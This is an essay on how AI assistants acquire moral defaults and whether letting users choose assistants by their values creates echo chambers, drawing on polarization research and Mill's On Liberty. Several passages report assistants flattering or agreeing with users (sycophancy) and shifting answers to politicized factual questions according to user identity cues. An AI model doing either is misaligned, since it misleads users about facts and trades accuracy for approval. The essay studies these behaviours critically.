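# Choosing AI assistants by their values, and the risk of moral echo chambers

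## One assistant for everyone, or one for each set of values

An AI assistant is a product, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, that lets a person talk with a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a huge body of existing text. People use assistants for help with spreadsheets and cover letters, but they also ask whether euthanasia should be legal, whether the death penalty is just, and whether they owe an estranged brother a phone call. The assistant has to respond somehow, even if the user has given no instructions about values. Its moral default is what it says, stresses or declines to say about a contested moral question when it has no such instructions.

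A few large companies make the best-known AI assistants, so one set of moral defaults can reach many millions of people. One remedy is to offer assistants with different moral outlooks and let people choose. But people may choose the assistant that already agrees with them and hear less from anyone who doesn't. One shared set of defaults would then be replaced by several, each reinforcing the views of the people who chose it.

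### Where moral defaults come from

Training starts with text, much of it from the internet, and the company decides what goes in. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor who studies technology and polarization, told the Washington Post that this text tends to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic people (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models' moral judgments with global surveys and found that the models made the world look more uniform and more permissive than the surveys do. One of the models was GPT-2 Large, from 2019, so this is weak evidence about present products. But GPT-2 never went through the later stages of training, so any lean it has can only have come from text.

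Companies then fine-tune the model on human ratings. They hire people to score alternative answers and train the model to produce more answers like those that scored well. The model learns the raters' sense of a good answer to a question about divorce as well as their sense of good grammar. For this reason, *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, recommends that companies recruit raters from a wider range of political and geographic backgrounds. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a paper on how language models give personal advice, describes models that validate, hedge and steer away from harm, but don't offer the "you ought to" that an actual moral community would supply. It names fine-tuning on ratings as one plausible source of this manner, which is also a moral default even though it contains no explicit opinion.

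Companies also write rules for how their models handle moral questions. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models, OpenAI (2025) asked them to give context without taking a stance on questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, but to say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Anthropic asks Claude for "professional reticence" about its own opinions on hot-button issues such as abortion, while leaving it free to discuss the arguments. Hardly anyone will dispute the examples of slavery and genocide, but somebody had to decide which questions are contested and which are settled, and many people consider abortion or euthanasia settled. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that intelligence alone cannot tell a model which ethical trade-offs to make, and that the company's models do not yet fully follow the rules,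 partly because training can teach unintended behaviour.

The last layer is the system prompt, which contains instructions that the model's developer or another business places before the conversation. The user usually doesn't see them. Anthropic compares a business that builds on Claude to an employer who takes on a worker from a staffing agency whose own code of conduct comes first. Within that code, the business can give Claude a persona and change its defaults. So a company that wants to sell an assistant with a religious or political outlook can write a page of instructions for an existing model instead of training its own, though what the model learned in training also affects its answers and can work against those instructions.

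### Opinions, emphasis and refusals

A default can show when a model presents a political view as its own, gives one legitimate side more room than another, or declines to engage without a good reason. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists these among five kinds of political bias. The other two are dismissing the user's viewpoint and amplifying it.

Opinions are the easiest to spot. For the Post's test, Schaul asked the models behind several assistants more than two dozen political questions and capped each answer at 30 words. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and supported abolishing the electoral college. Google's model gave both sides more than 90 percent of the time. OpenAI could not replicate the result, and Anthropic objected that people don't use its products this way. The cap does leave little room for a second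 view, although Google's model usually included one.

OpenAI's estimate is very different: fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Both figures can be right, because OpenAI's covers all responses, including recipes and code, while the Post asked only about hot-button issues. OpenAI's figure also depends on grading by one of its own models.

Emphasis is harder to catch because every sentence in a lopsided answer can be true. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure it in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They used 60 questions, eight models and a representative sample of 1,208 people in the United States, and scored how much of the range of viewpoints the models' answers covered. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 is full coverage.

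Refusals seem rarer in ordinary use, at least in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI. They become common when a tester demands that an assistant pick an option on a political quiz. Brookings found that Gemini refused every time and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused often, even after several nudges. Refusing everyone equally favours nobody, but an assistant that will draft a speech for only one side of a dispute has taken that side, even if it states no opinion.

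A systematic lean in answers toward one political or moral side, by any of these routes, is usually called slant. Most attempts to measure it concern American party politics, which is only part of morality and perhaps not the part where people most need advice.

### The fear of a moral monoculture

A moral monoculture is a state in which one set of moral defaults reaches nearly all users. Schoolbooks and television networks also reached nearly everyone, but *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) gives a reason to worry more about assistants. An assistant talks with the same person repeatedly, explaining decisions and justifying choices, which is how people ordinarily form moral judgments. People also resist persuasion when they suspect a hidden agenda, but may not suspect a machine of having one. The Stanford political economist Andrew Hall adds, in Free Systems' *AI's Political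 Architecture*, that people treat an assistant as an adviser and cannot easily see the assumptions behind its answers.

A shared assistant also raises the question of who sets its defaults. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, called the answer idiotic and promised a fix. The next day, Brookings recounts, the new version answered low fertility. Whichever answer one prefers, one man's objection changed the default for every Grok user. OpenAI has expressed a related concern about its own role, writing that if it trained models to obey or disobey instructions according to its view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

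Competition between companies does not remove the fear, because rivals that train on similar text with similar raters may produce models with similar values. Hall and two colleagues gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left, according to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025).

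Other evidence suggests that models differ in their values. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave models a questionnaire from moral psychology that measures how much weight a person puts on concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. The models differed from one another and from a nationally representative human sample, and the differences grew with the models' capability. *Recognition Without Authorization* cites a study by Sachdeva and van Nuenen that found low agreement between models on everyday dilemmas. So models might lean the same way on taxes and still disagree about the estranged brother. Present assistants are at most part of the way to the full moral monoculture that people fear.

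Letting users choose would produce a value-sorted market, in which assistants differ in moral or political outlook and users pick the one closest to their own. The American urban press once worked like this. In 1870 almost 90 percent of the urban dailies that covered politics advertised their tie to a party, a figure that Free Systems takes from the economists Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin. Such a market could suit a devout user who wants help living by her faith and may not want a survey of the world's ethical traditions each time she asks a question. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that the company would make ChatGPT's default as neutral as it could, but that the real solution was personalization, since people mean different things by "neutral". Hall has remarked that if people can leave for another assistant, no company dictates values to everyone. Brookings, however,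 expects rival partisan models to polarize an information system that is already in silos.

### Two users and one question

Suppose two people ask whether the law should restrict medical transition for minors, meaning puberty blockers, hormones and, more rarely, surgery for people under 18. Joan thinks it should, because she believes a teenager cannot consent to treatment that may permanently affect fertility. Pete thinks it should not, because he believes the decision belongs to the young person, the parents and the doctor, and that withholding treatment is itself harmful.

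With a single shared assistant, Joan and Pete get the same answer. If it works as OpenAI intends, it takes no stance, presents the strongest arguments for each position, and gives each view attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how much evidence supports it. Joan and Pete then each read some of the other's case. But the rule leaves much undecided, including whether the acceptance that counts is that of doctors, voters or governments. Major American medical associations have backed access to these treatments, while systematic reviews in Europe have rated the evidence for them as weak. An answer that opens with one of these facts and leaves the other to its last line is slanted, even if every sentence is true. Word choice can also slant an answer, since "gender-affirming care" is Pete's phrase and not Joan's.

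Some evidence shows which way current models lean on neighbouring questions. Northeastern University (2026) reported that a team there gave language models 825 questions on trans topics from the question-and-answer site Quora. Most of the questions expressed anti-trans sentiment, while most of the responses expressed pro-trans sentiment, and the models were especially bad at describing medical issues accurately. We can't tell from this result what Joan and Pete would read, because the questions ranged well beyond treatment for minors and people will dispute which sentences count as pro- or anti-trans. But it does make Joan more likely than Pete to complain. The American government has already complained. Brookings notes that its executive order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing lists "transgenderism" among its examples of ideological bias.

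If Joan and Pete each use an assistant that a company built for people with their outlook, Joan's answer starts with the lasting effects, the weak evidence and the age of the patients, while Pete's starts with the young people's distress and the harm of delay. Every line of both answers may be accurate, and neither user has to argue with a product whose makers they distrust. But Joan no longer hears Pete's reasons from her assistant. She can still come across them elsewhere, though she may dismiss them if the assistant has also taught her that the people who hold them are liars or fanatics. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "echo chamber" only for cases where people are taught this kind of distrust, not for those where the other side's reasons are merely left out.

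Joan and Pete can also get different answers from a single assistant that adapts to each of them. Joan asks how to stop doctors from experimenting on children, while Pete asks why politicians are taking health care away from trans kids. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tested two models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, and found that cues to a user's identity changed their answers even to politicized questions of fact. Older users were more likely to get conservative answers. In OpenAI's own tests, its models stayed close to neutral when the wording was calm but showed moderate bias when it was emotionally charged, and charged liberal wording had the largest effect. One cause may be sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or candour.

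Unlike Joan, who chose her conservative assistant and knows roughly what she got, neither user here chose anything or can see that the other got a different answer. This is a filter bubble, in which automatic personalization narrows the information people see. OpenAI tries to prevent such hidden personalization by requiring its assistant to stay objective unless explicitly instructed otherwise, such as when a user asks for another point of view.

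### The worry in five premises

The worry about a value-sorted market comes to this argument:

1. Assistants differ morally. Joan's and Pete's products give different answers about medical transition, and the difference goes deeper than the name and the logo.
2. Users pick the assistant that agrees with them. With the whole market open to her, Joan takes the congruent assistant, the one whose slant matches her own outlook.
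3. They consult little else. Joan does not put the question to Pete's assistant as well, and she doesn't get his side from newspapers, friends or relatives.
4. Talking with the assistant hardens their views or cuts them off from opposing ones.
5. The result is no better than a shared default.

The argument fails if any one of its five premises is false, so modest doubts about each one add up. If, for illustration, someone gave each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, supposing the earlier ones are true, they would give all five together about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵).

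Assistants might not have the values their makers advertise. Musk promotes Grok as "anti-woke", yet Schaul found in the Post's test that it gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. If that is typical, Joan can change assistants and keep much the same moral default. Even if assistants do have the advertised values, people might not want them. Free Systems reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents in Hall's research all rated unslanted answers higher in quality than answers that leaned their own way. But rating an answer in a survey is different from choosing a product, and people may also choose on price or use whatever their employer installed.

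Joan might also take the congruent assistant and keep her other sources. She might use a second assistant too, which economists call multi-homing. An assistant that is only one of several sources can't easily cut someone off from other views. Schaul cites a March 2026 survey which found that few Americans turned to AI directly for help in understanding politics, though nearly half used it at least occasionally for news.

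The premise about hardening combines two claims, that Joan grows more certain and that she forgets Pete has any arguments. Either could be true without the other, and either would be enough for the argument. But both could be false, because a like-minded adviser might be the one that can present Pete's best argument to her without putting her on guard.

The last premise is a comparison, so it can be false even if everything before it is true. A moral mistake in a shared default reaches nearly everyone at the same time, whereas if the mistake is in Joan's assistant, Pete and the other users of his assistant can still object, provided that Joan's side can still hear them.

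## What filter bubbles and echo chambers are, and what was found on social media

Whether Joan's side can still hear Pete's depends partly on whether his reasons reach them and partly on whether they trust the people who give those reasons. Writers on politics and the internet use "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" for failures of both kinds. *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) notes that systematic reviews have found so many definitions in the research, some of them unstated, that readers often cannot compare the results.

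### Four terms that people run together

Selective exposure is the tendency to choose sources that agree with what one already believes. For example, Joan subscribes to two conservative newspapers and skips the liberal one because it annoys her. She makes this choice herself and can change it.

A filter bubble is the limited range of information people see when software selects it for them. The internet activist Eli Pariser coined the term around 2010 and used it as the title of a 2011 book. He worried that search engines and social networks record what people click on, infer what they like and show them more of it, without users knowing that the selection is personalized or what is missing from it. The idea of personalized news was older. In 1995 Nicholas Negroponte, who ran the MIT Media Lab, looked forward to a "Daily Me", a newspaper that a computer would put together for a single reader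 who wanted a personal edition.

To illustrate the problem, Pariser asked friends to search Google for "Egypt" during the 2011 revolution. One friend's first page of results had prominent links to the revolution, and another's had none. The journalist Jacob Weisberg then asked five people with different politics to run several searches, and found only minor differences, which didn't seem political. Both tests were far too small to show whether filter bubbles were common.

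C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018) introduced the term "epistemic bubble" for a network of sources that leaves out relevant voices. The omission can result from selective exposure, personalization, or moving to a neighbourhood where everyone votes the same way. The sources in the network can all be reliable. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from intelligent, honest professors of aesthetics. He would hear about every new development in opera and ballet but might not learn that his country was sliding into fascism. He considers epistemic bubbles fragile because a person who comes across the missing voices has no reason to dismiss them.

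Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community whose members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders. They build up the standing of insiders and treat outsiders as unreliable, malicious or dishonest. Members must share certain core beliefs, including those that justify the distrust. Nguyen adapts the idea from Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's research on the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh. Limbaugh constantly attacked the mainstream media and gave his listeners a vocabulary of their own. He also explained opposing views in ways that discredited anyone who held them, so his listeners could hear those views every day without being much swayed by them.

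Suppose Joan's assistant gives her Pete's reasons in full and adds that the doctors who offer them care only about money. This assistant would score higher on any count of viewpoints covered than one that left those reasons out, but it could do more harm.

### Reading the other side in order to mock it

Suppose Joan's neighbour Walt reads liberal columnists every morning and sends the silliest lines to his friends. He seeks out people he disagrees with, so he isn't practising selective exposure in the usual sense. He isn't in a filter bubble either, because software that tracks his clicks will probably send him more liberal columns. If a researcher recorded his reading for a month, it would look unusually balanced.

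He may still be in an echo chamber, depending on why he laughs. If he follows the arguments and finds them bad, he is just a reader with firm opinions. But people he trusts may have told him that liberal columnists are liars who call anyone who notices their lies a bigot. Then a column that calls such people bigots is what he expected, and it makes him trust his friends a little more. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this "evidential preemption". A leader who predicts what outsiders will say makes it less persuasive to followers when they hear it, and gets credit for the prediction.

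Nguyen gives the real example of an online forum whose members believed that a Washington pizzeria was the site of a child trafficking ring. One member went there with a rifle, found no children and gave himself up. The others decided that he was a paid actor, and took this as further confirmation of a powerful conspiracy.

Walt, however, looks for the silliest lines, and a person can read fifty bad arguments for a position without reading a good one. If that happens to Walt, he has a gap in his coverage after all, and counting the articles he opens won't reveal it.

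Distrust can also be correct. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have done well to believe that most people were corrupt and out to undermine his true beliefs. From the inside, his beliefs would look much like those of someone in an echo chamber, but his distrust was based on how people actually behaved, while an echo chamber discredits outsiders for being outsiders. This makes the concept hard to apply to a branded assistant. If Joan's assistant warns her about a clinic that really did mislead parents, the warning is useful. A critic who accuses the assistant of building an echo chamber has to show that its warnings are undeserved, and Joan and the critic may disagree about that.

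### Group polarization when the group is a person and a machine

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned in 2001 that the internet was letting people restrict themselves to their own points of view. He worried mainly about group polarization, in which people who already lean one way and talk mostly with each other tend to lean further that way. In 2005 Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie put about sixty people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs into small groups with others from their own town to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterward, the Boulder groups were more liberal, most of the Colorado Springs groups were more conservative, and people within a group disagreed less, even when they gave their opinions anonymously.

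Part of the explanation is the arguments people hear. If six people who mildly favour restricting medical transition discuss it, most of the reasons they raise will support restriction, and each person will learn new ones. People also want the group to think well of them. Someone who finds that the others are more committed than she assumed may move towards their view to keep their approval, and when several people do this, the whole group shifts.

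The argument-pool effect doesn't require a group. If Joan's assistant gives her nine reasons for restriction and one weak reason against, her stock of reasons changes much as it would have in Colorado Springs, and probably faster, because the assistant doesn't run out of reasons. But the model behind the assistant has usually also learned Pete's arguments, which six conservatives in a room may not know, and Joan can ask for them unless the company has blocked them.

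The desire for approval doesn't carry over to AI assistants as easily. Joan has no fellow group members to keep up with, and a sycophantic assistant will agree with her whatever her view, so she doesn't have to change it to win approval. That agreement might make her more confident in a moderate opinion without making the opinion more extreme. Social pressure could return if people post their assistant's answers for their friends' approval, or if their choice of assistant becomes a public sign of their views.

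Agreement also raises confidence, and Nguyen's warning about this applies directly to choosing an assistant by its values. He borrows Wittgenstein's example of a man who reads several copies of the same newspaper and treats each one as further evidence that the headline is true. Nguyen then imagines someone who believes in the Paleo diet and picks his advisers because they believe in it too. Even if they all reached that belief independently, their agreement is very little evidence for it, because he selected them for agreeing. Likewise, if Joan chose her assistant because it agreed with her about medical transition, that agreement is no reason for her to become more certain. If her sister and her pastor use the same product and repeat what it told them, their agreement adds little more evidence than extra copies of the same newspaper would, unless they have good reasons of their own for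 trusting the product.

A single voice can teach distrust, as Limbaugh did, and a company could have its assistant do the same by giving it a page of instructions to attack outsiders. But Nguyen's definition of an echo chamber requires a community with shared beliefs, so Joan using an assistant by herself doesn't qualify, though a large group of subscribers who all regard other assistants as propaganda might.

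### What people came across online

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, put Sunstein's warning to a test. For each news outlet they worked out what share of its audience was conservative, leaving out people who called themselves middle of the road. A person's conservative exposure is the average of that share over the outlets she uses. Their measure of segregation, the isolation index, is

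isolation index = average exposure of conservatives − average exposure of liberals.

The index is 100 if conservatives read only foxnews.com and liberals only nytimes.com, and 0 if everyone reads only cnn.com. In 2009 audience data for 119 of the larger news and opinion sites, the average conservative had an exposure of 60.6 percent and the average liberal 53.1 percent, so the index was 7.5. The study also calculated the index for older media and, using a national survey, for the people Americans knew in person.

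| Source of news or contact | Isolation index |
| --- | --- |
| Broadcast television | 1.8 |
| Cable television | 3.3 |
| Magazines | 4.7 |
| Local newspapers | 4.8 |
| Internet news | 7.5 |
| National newspapers | 10.4 |
| Voluntary associations | 14.5 |
| Work | 16.8 |
| Neighbourhood | 18.7 |
| Family | 24.3 |
| Trusted friends | 30.3 |

The figures for magazines and local newspapers come from The Journalist's Resource; the working paper's were somewhat lower. The Benton Institute reproduces an estimate that removing the internet would have reduced the segregation of all news consumption from 5.1 to 4.1. So the internet did separate people a little, but much less than their families did.

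The comparison with families is less reliable than the one with newspapers. Survey respondents reported how many relatives or colleagues they were "pretty certain" were strongly liberal or strongly conservative, while the website figures also included people who leaned only somewhat. Counting only strong and visible partisans probably makes personal life look more divided than it is.

Brown, Ventura and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation*, matched about 950,000 Twitter users to American voter files. They compared the politics of each person's thousand nearest registered neighbours with the estimated politics of the accounts that person followed. For the median Democrat, 71 percent of neighbours and 66 percent of followed accounts were Democrats. For the median Republican, 57 percent of neighbours and 51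 percent of followed accounts were Republicans. The main exception was Republicans over 60, who had a larger share of like-minded accounts online than like-minded neighbours. At the far end of the range, too, more than 80 percent of the accounts some people followed were on their own side. The comparison assumes that people have as much contact with a neighbour as with an account they follow, which probably overstates their contact with neighbours.

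Two habits kept the isolation index low in 2009. Most people got their news from a few large, fairly central sites, and the people who visited extreme sites also visited many others. For example, visitors to rushlimbaugh.com were more likely than the typical online news reader to have visited nytimes.com. A value-sorted market would close people off only if users of assistants lacked both habits. But Walt has the second habit too. Nguyen complains that researchers keep citing figures like these, including results by Seth Flaxman and colleagues on social media and search engines, as proof that echo chambers don't exist, when the figures are evidence only about epistemic bubbles. Gentzkow and Shapiro avoid this mistake by warning that their data don't show how people turn what they read into beliefs.

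Facebook's feed used the kind of ranking software that Pariser feared. *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015), a study from inside the company, tracked what news 10.1 million American users' friends shared, what the feed showed them, and what they clicked on. The mix of news was already limited by what friends shared, with only 24 percent of the political news from liberals' friends coming from the other side, compared with 35 percent for conservatives. Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's choices about what to click did more than the ranking to limit what they read from the other side.

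That result suggests that selective exposure is a bigger problem than the filter bubble. But the users studied were the minority who stated their politics on their profiles, and they may choose more partisan news than most people. Ranking also learns from earlier clicks, which makes the two causes hard to separate. A 2025 systematic review by Ahmmad and colleagues gave personalization a larger role, particularly for young people. Because the definitions are still unsettled, it is too early to say which problem is bigger.

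### An experiment with Facebook feeds

People with strong views seek out like-minded sources, so a correlation between strong views and like-minded sources doesn't establish which causes the other. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem by changing real users' feeds during the 2020 presidential election. Employees of Meta, which owns Facebook, worked on the project, but the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication of the results.

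Among all adult American users, the median user got 50.4 percent of their content from sources on their own political side and 14.7 percent from sources on the other. About one user in five got more than three quarters from their own side. Politics made up only 6.9 percent of what the median user saw, so most of this like-minded content was presumably not political, such as holiday photographs.

The experiment involved 23,377 people who agreed to take part. For three months, Facebook moved all posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups, political or not, down the feeds of a randomly chosen half. The share of like-minded content in their feeds fell to 36.2 percent, compared with 53.7 percent in the control group. Content from the other side rose from 20.7 to 27.9 percent, and content from sources that leaned neither way rose more, from 25.6 to 35.9 percent. This group also saw less uncivil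 language and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation.

Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable change in participants' attitudes on any of the eight main measures they had chosen in advance, which included hostility to the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of 0.12 would move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 55th. They also looked for effects in particular groups, such as strong partisans and people with the most one-sided feeds, and found none in 272 comparisons.

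Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *The Internet, Political Polarization, and the 2016 Election*, found that over twenty years polarization had grown twice as much among Americans aged 65 and older as among those under 40, although the older group used social media much less. If social media were the main cause, polarization should have grown more among the younger group.

### Why attitudes did not follow

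One reason is that Facebook provides only a small part of most people's information. Someone whose feed changes still watches the same television and talks to the same friends and spouse. Persuasion is also difficult in general, and especially so during a bitter presidential election.

The percentages also make the change in political content look larger than it was. A typical person in the control group saw 267 items a day, about 55 of them from the other side, while a typical person in the treatment group saw 255, about 71 of them from the other side. If 7 percent of the additional 16 items were political, people in the treatment group saw roughly one more political post a day from the other side. Nguyen says that epistemic bubbles burst when people come across the arguments they have missed, but one extra post a day may not contain an argument. The experiment is therefore a weak test of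 his claim, though it is a strong test of what a company can achieve by adjusting a feed.

Trust may explain some of the rest. People in the treatment group were slightly less likely than the control group to react to a given post from the other side, and more likely to react to a given post from their own. If they had learned to distrust the other side, seeing more of its posts would have no effect or would annoy them. An experiment around Argentina's 2019 presidential debate, reported in 2026, partly fits this explanation. Encouraging Twitter users to interact with the other side increased polarization among those in politically segregated networks and had little effect on everyone else. But taking Twitter away from users in segregated networks also increased their polarization, which distrust of the other side doesn't obviously explain.

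For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content but did not increase it, and they say that increasing it might do more harm than reducing it did good. The worry about people choosing AI assistants by their values is that they would hear more like-minded content, over years, and sometimes while their opinions are still forming. The Facebook result is a reason to doubt that hearing more from one's own side automatically makes a person extreme, but it cannot show that an assistant that shares its user's values would be harmless.

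### From a feed to an assistant

An assistant writes its text in response to its user, whereas a feed selects from posts that other people wrote for their own purposes. If Joan has a doubt about restriction, her assistant can answer that doubt in her own terms, and answer again if she isn't satisfied. Much of what appears in a feed is unrelated to what its reader was wondering about, which may be one reason feeds persuade so little. An assistant's answers could therefore have a larger effect than the Facebook findings suggest, in whichever direction they lean.

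Joan's conversation with her assistant is also private, so no cousin can comment that it's nonsense, as one could under a Facebook post. Privacy also relieves some pressure, because she can admit that Pete has a point without her friends seeing it. But it makes the problem harder to study, since researchers can't observe a million separate conversations the way Gentzkow and Shapiro could look up a website's audience.

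An assistant can also combine many sources into one answer in one tone, with no opposing post underneath. Even the unaltered feeds in the Facebook experiment carried dozens of items a day from the other side, under the names of the people who posted them. If an assistant's answer is slanted, Joan sees nothing beside it that would make her suspect so, and she would have to ask a follow-up question or open another assistant to find out.

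Finally, people use assistants mostly for non-political tasks. This could dilute the effect, as it may have done on Facebook. But practical work can also build trust. Nguyen notes that people trust mechanical engineers because they make things that work, and then extend that trust to physicists, whom they cannot check. Similarly, after an assistant has repaired Joan's spreadsheet forty times, she may take its word about a clinic.

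That kind of trust could also help. Nguyen describes Derek Black, the child of a neo-Nazi and a white nationalist radio star as a teenager. At college almost everyone shunned Black, but a Jewish student, Matthew Stevenson, kept inviting him to Shabbat dinners. Black slowly came to trust him and eventually gave up the movement. Nguyen concludes that people leave echo chambers by coming to trust an outsider, not by being given supposedly neutral facts. Joan's congruent assistant starts with some of the trust that Stevenson had to earn. If it used that trust to tell her that Pete is a decent man with serious reasons, it might persuade her where Pete could not. Only experiments on conversations can establish whether assistants narrow or widen people's views in practice.

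### Disagreements about facts and about morals

Joan and Pete disagree about facts, such as how many young people later regret treatment, and about morals, such as whether a 15-year-old can consent to it. A fact-checker can read the studies on regret, judge how good they are and sometimes show that one of the two is wrong. A fact-checker can't settle the moral questions this way, because Joan and Pete could accept the same rate of regret and she could still think it far too high while he thought it acceptable given the relief treatment brings to the others.

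A patient who knows nothing about surgery can still compare how many of each surgeon's patients survive, but there is no similar measure for moral advisers. Nguyen uses the term "cognitive island" for a field that has no empirical method for checking whether a supposed expert is one, and he suggests that morality and aesthetics may both be examples. In such a field, people have to judge advisers by whether the advice seems right to them, so they pick advisers who agree with them, and the agreement then makes them more confident. Nguyen calls the result a "personal" echo chamber and distinguishes it from the social kind that Limbaugh built. A personal echo chamber can form entirely through well-intentioned choices, without a campaign of distrust.

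Joan is in this position when she chooses an assistant by its values. She can test its arithmetic and look up some of its medical claims, but she can hardly test its moral judgment except by asking it about questions where she already has an opinion. Choosing the assistant whose answers seem good to her is reasonable, and it is also the circular procedure that Nguyen describes. Judging a shared assistant this way would be circular too, although she would be more likely to find that it sometimes disagreed with her.

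Moral distrust can spread to facts too. Limbaugh's followers had reason to think that anyone who rejected his views was morally unsound and so generally untrustworthy. Nguyen admits to a milder form of this distrust. If a group favours therapy to change people's sexual orientation, he discounts whatever it says on any social or moral topic. Pete might judge Joan's sources in the same way, and then he would disbelieve their figures on regret even if the figures were right. A fact-check wouldn't help, because he would judge its author in the same way.

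None of the eight main measures in the Facebook experiment tested whether people could still give the other side's moral reasons, so a person could lose that ability without any change in the results. Moral opinions can be corrected without a fact-checker. Someone can point out that Joan's principle about consent would also forbid a treatment she approves of, or describe what it was like to wait three years for help. Someone could also show Pete a case where his own principle gives an answer he can't accept. Joan and Pete are less likely to hear such things from people or assistants that already agree with them.

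## Why Mill thought people must hear the other side

If Joan is right about medical transition, it isn't obvious what she would lose by never hearing from Pete. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the best-known answer in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He was attacking censorship, both by governments and by a public that punishes unpopular opinions. A market where people choose assistants by their values censors nobody, since Pete's assistant is on sale alongside Joan's, and part of Mill's argument supports such a market. But he also thought people need to hear from their opponents directly, which they may not do if everyone buys an assistant that agrees with them.

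### Four grounds for open discussion

Mill's first reason is that the silenced opinion may be true. People who silence an opinion because they are certain it is false treat their own certainty as proof. Mill objected to deciding a question for other people without letting them hear the other side, not to feeling certain, and he didn't think good intentions protected anyone from error. One of his examples is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, who persecuted the Christians even though he had better reason than almost anyone to think himself wise and good.

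This ground counts more against a single shared assistant than against Joan's. If one company treats a contested question as settled and nearly everyone uses its product, the company has come close to deciding the question for them. But Joan chose her assistant and can stop using it, and a rival company is making Pete's case.

The second ground is that a mistaken opinion may hold part of the truth. Mill thought this was the most common case. In the eighteenth century, he wrote, nearly all educated people greatly admired civilization and modern science. Rousseau attacked both and was further from the truth than they were, but he saw the worth of a simple life and the harm of artificial manners, which they had missed. Few people can weigh two such half-truths fairly, so Mill expected them to be weighed through a struggle between committed opponents. Joan may be right that a 15-year-old can't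 consent to losing her fertility, and Pete may be right that delay does harm. A legislature could write a law that takes account of both points, even if Joan and Pete never conceded anything.

For the third ground, Mill supposes that the accepted opinion is entirely true. Even then, if nobody contests it, most people will hold it as a prejudice, with little grasp of the reasons for it. He calls an opinion held this way "a dead dogma, not a living truth". Geometry is an exception, since a student can understand a proof without meeting anyone who denies the theorem. But in morals, religion and politics, he estimates that three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of answering whatever seems to favour a different one.

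The fourth ground is that people eventually forget what the opinion means, as well as the reasons for it. Mill's example is the Christians of his own day. They sincerely said that the poor are blessed and that if someone takes your cloak, you should give him your coat too, but in practice they followed the customs of their class. The early Christians, who had to answer enemies, understood how their beliefs required them to live.

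A society can satisfy the first two grounds by containing many views, as long as some people listen to more than one of them. Mill says that facts and arguments have no effect until somebody brings them before the mind, so two camps that never hear each other wouldn't be enough. But judges, researchers and undecided voters could do much of the listening for everyone. The third and fourth grounds require each person to listen for herself, because they concern how she holds her own belief. Pete's objections don't improve Joan's understanding if only other people hear them. Macleod (2021) explains in *Truth, Discussion, and Free Speech in On Liberty II* that knowledge, for Mill, includes being able to connect a belief to its grounds and to meet counterarguments. Mill also knew that free discussion doesn't guarantee such knowledge.

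So a value-sorted market could do well on the first two grounds and badly on the other two. Mill describes something like the bad outcome, in which a creed stops spreading and becomes one of the recognized sects. Most members have inherited the creed, avoid arguments against it, and don't offer outsiders arguments for it.

But Mill also makes a point in the market's favour. A sect's distinctive doctrines tend to stay more alive than those all sects share, because its members have to defend them more often. Joan has probably thought harder about medical transition than about why stealing is wrong. Rival assistants might keep such disputes going, while a moral monoculture would let them die out. But the benefit comes from having to answer opponents, and Joan could let her assistant answer them for her.

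### Knowing only one's own side

Mill writes in the chapter that "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." He grants that such a person's reasons may be good and that nobody may have refuted them. But if the person can't refute the reasons on the other side, or doesn't know what they are, he has no ground for preferring either opinion. Mill says the rational thing would be to suspend judgment, but in practice such a person follows an authority or takes the side he feels most drawn to.

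Suppose Joan can explain clearly why a teenager can't consent to treatment that may permanently affect fertility. Pete would reply that parents and doctors already consent to cancer treatment with the same effect, and that puberty is permanent too, so waiting is also an irreversible choice made for the patient. Joan may have a good answer, such as that cancer kills and doctors can diagnose it with far more certainty. But until she has faced the objection, she can't know whether her principle is about fertility, consent, or the quality of the evidence. Her conclusion may still be correct, but her reason for it is incomplete even by her own standards.

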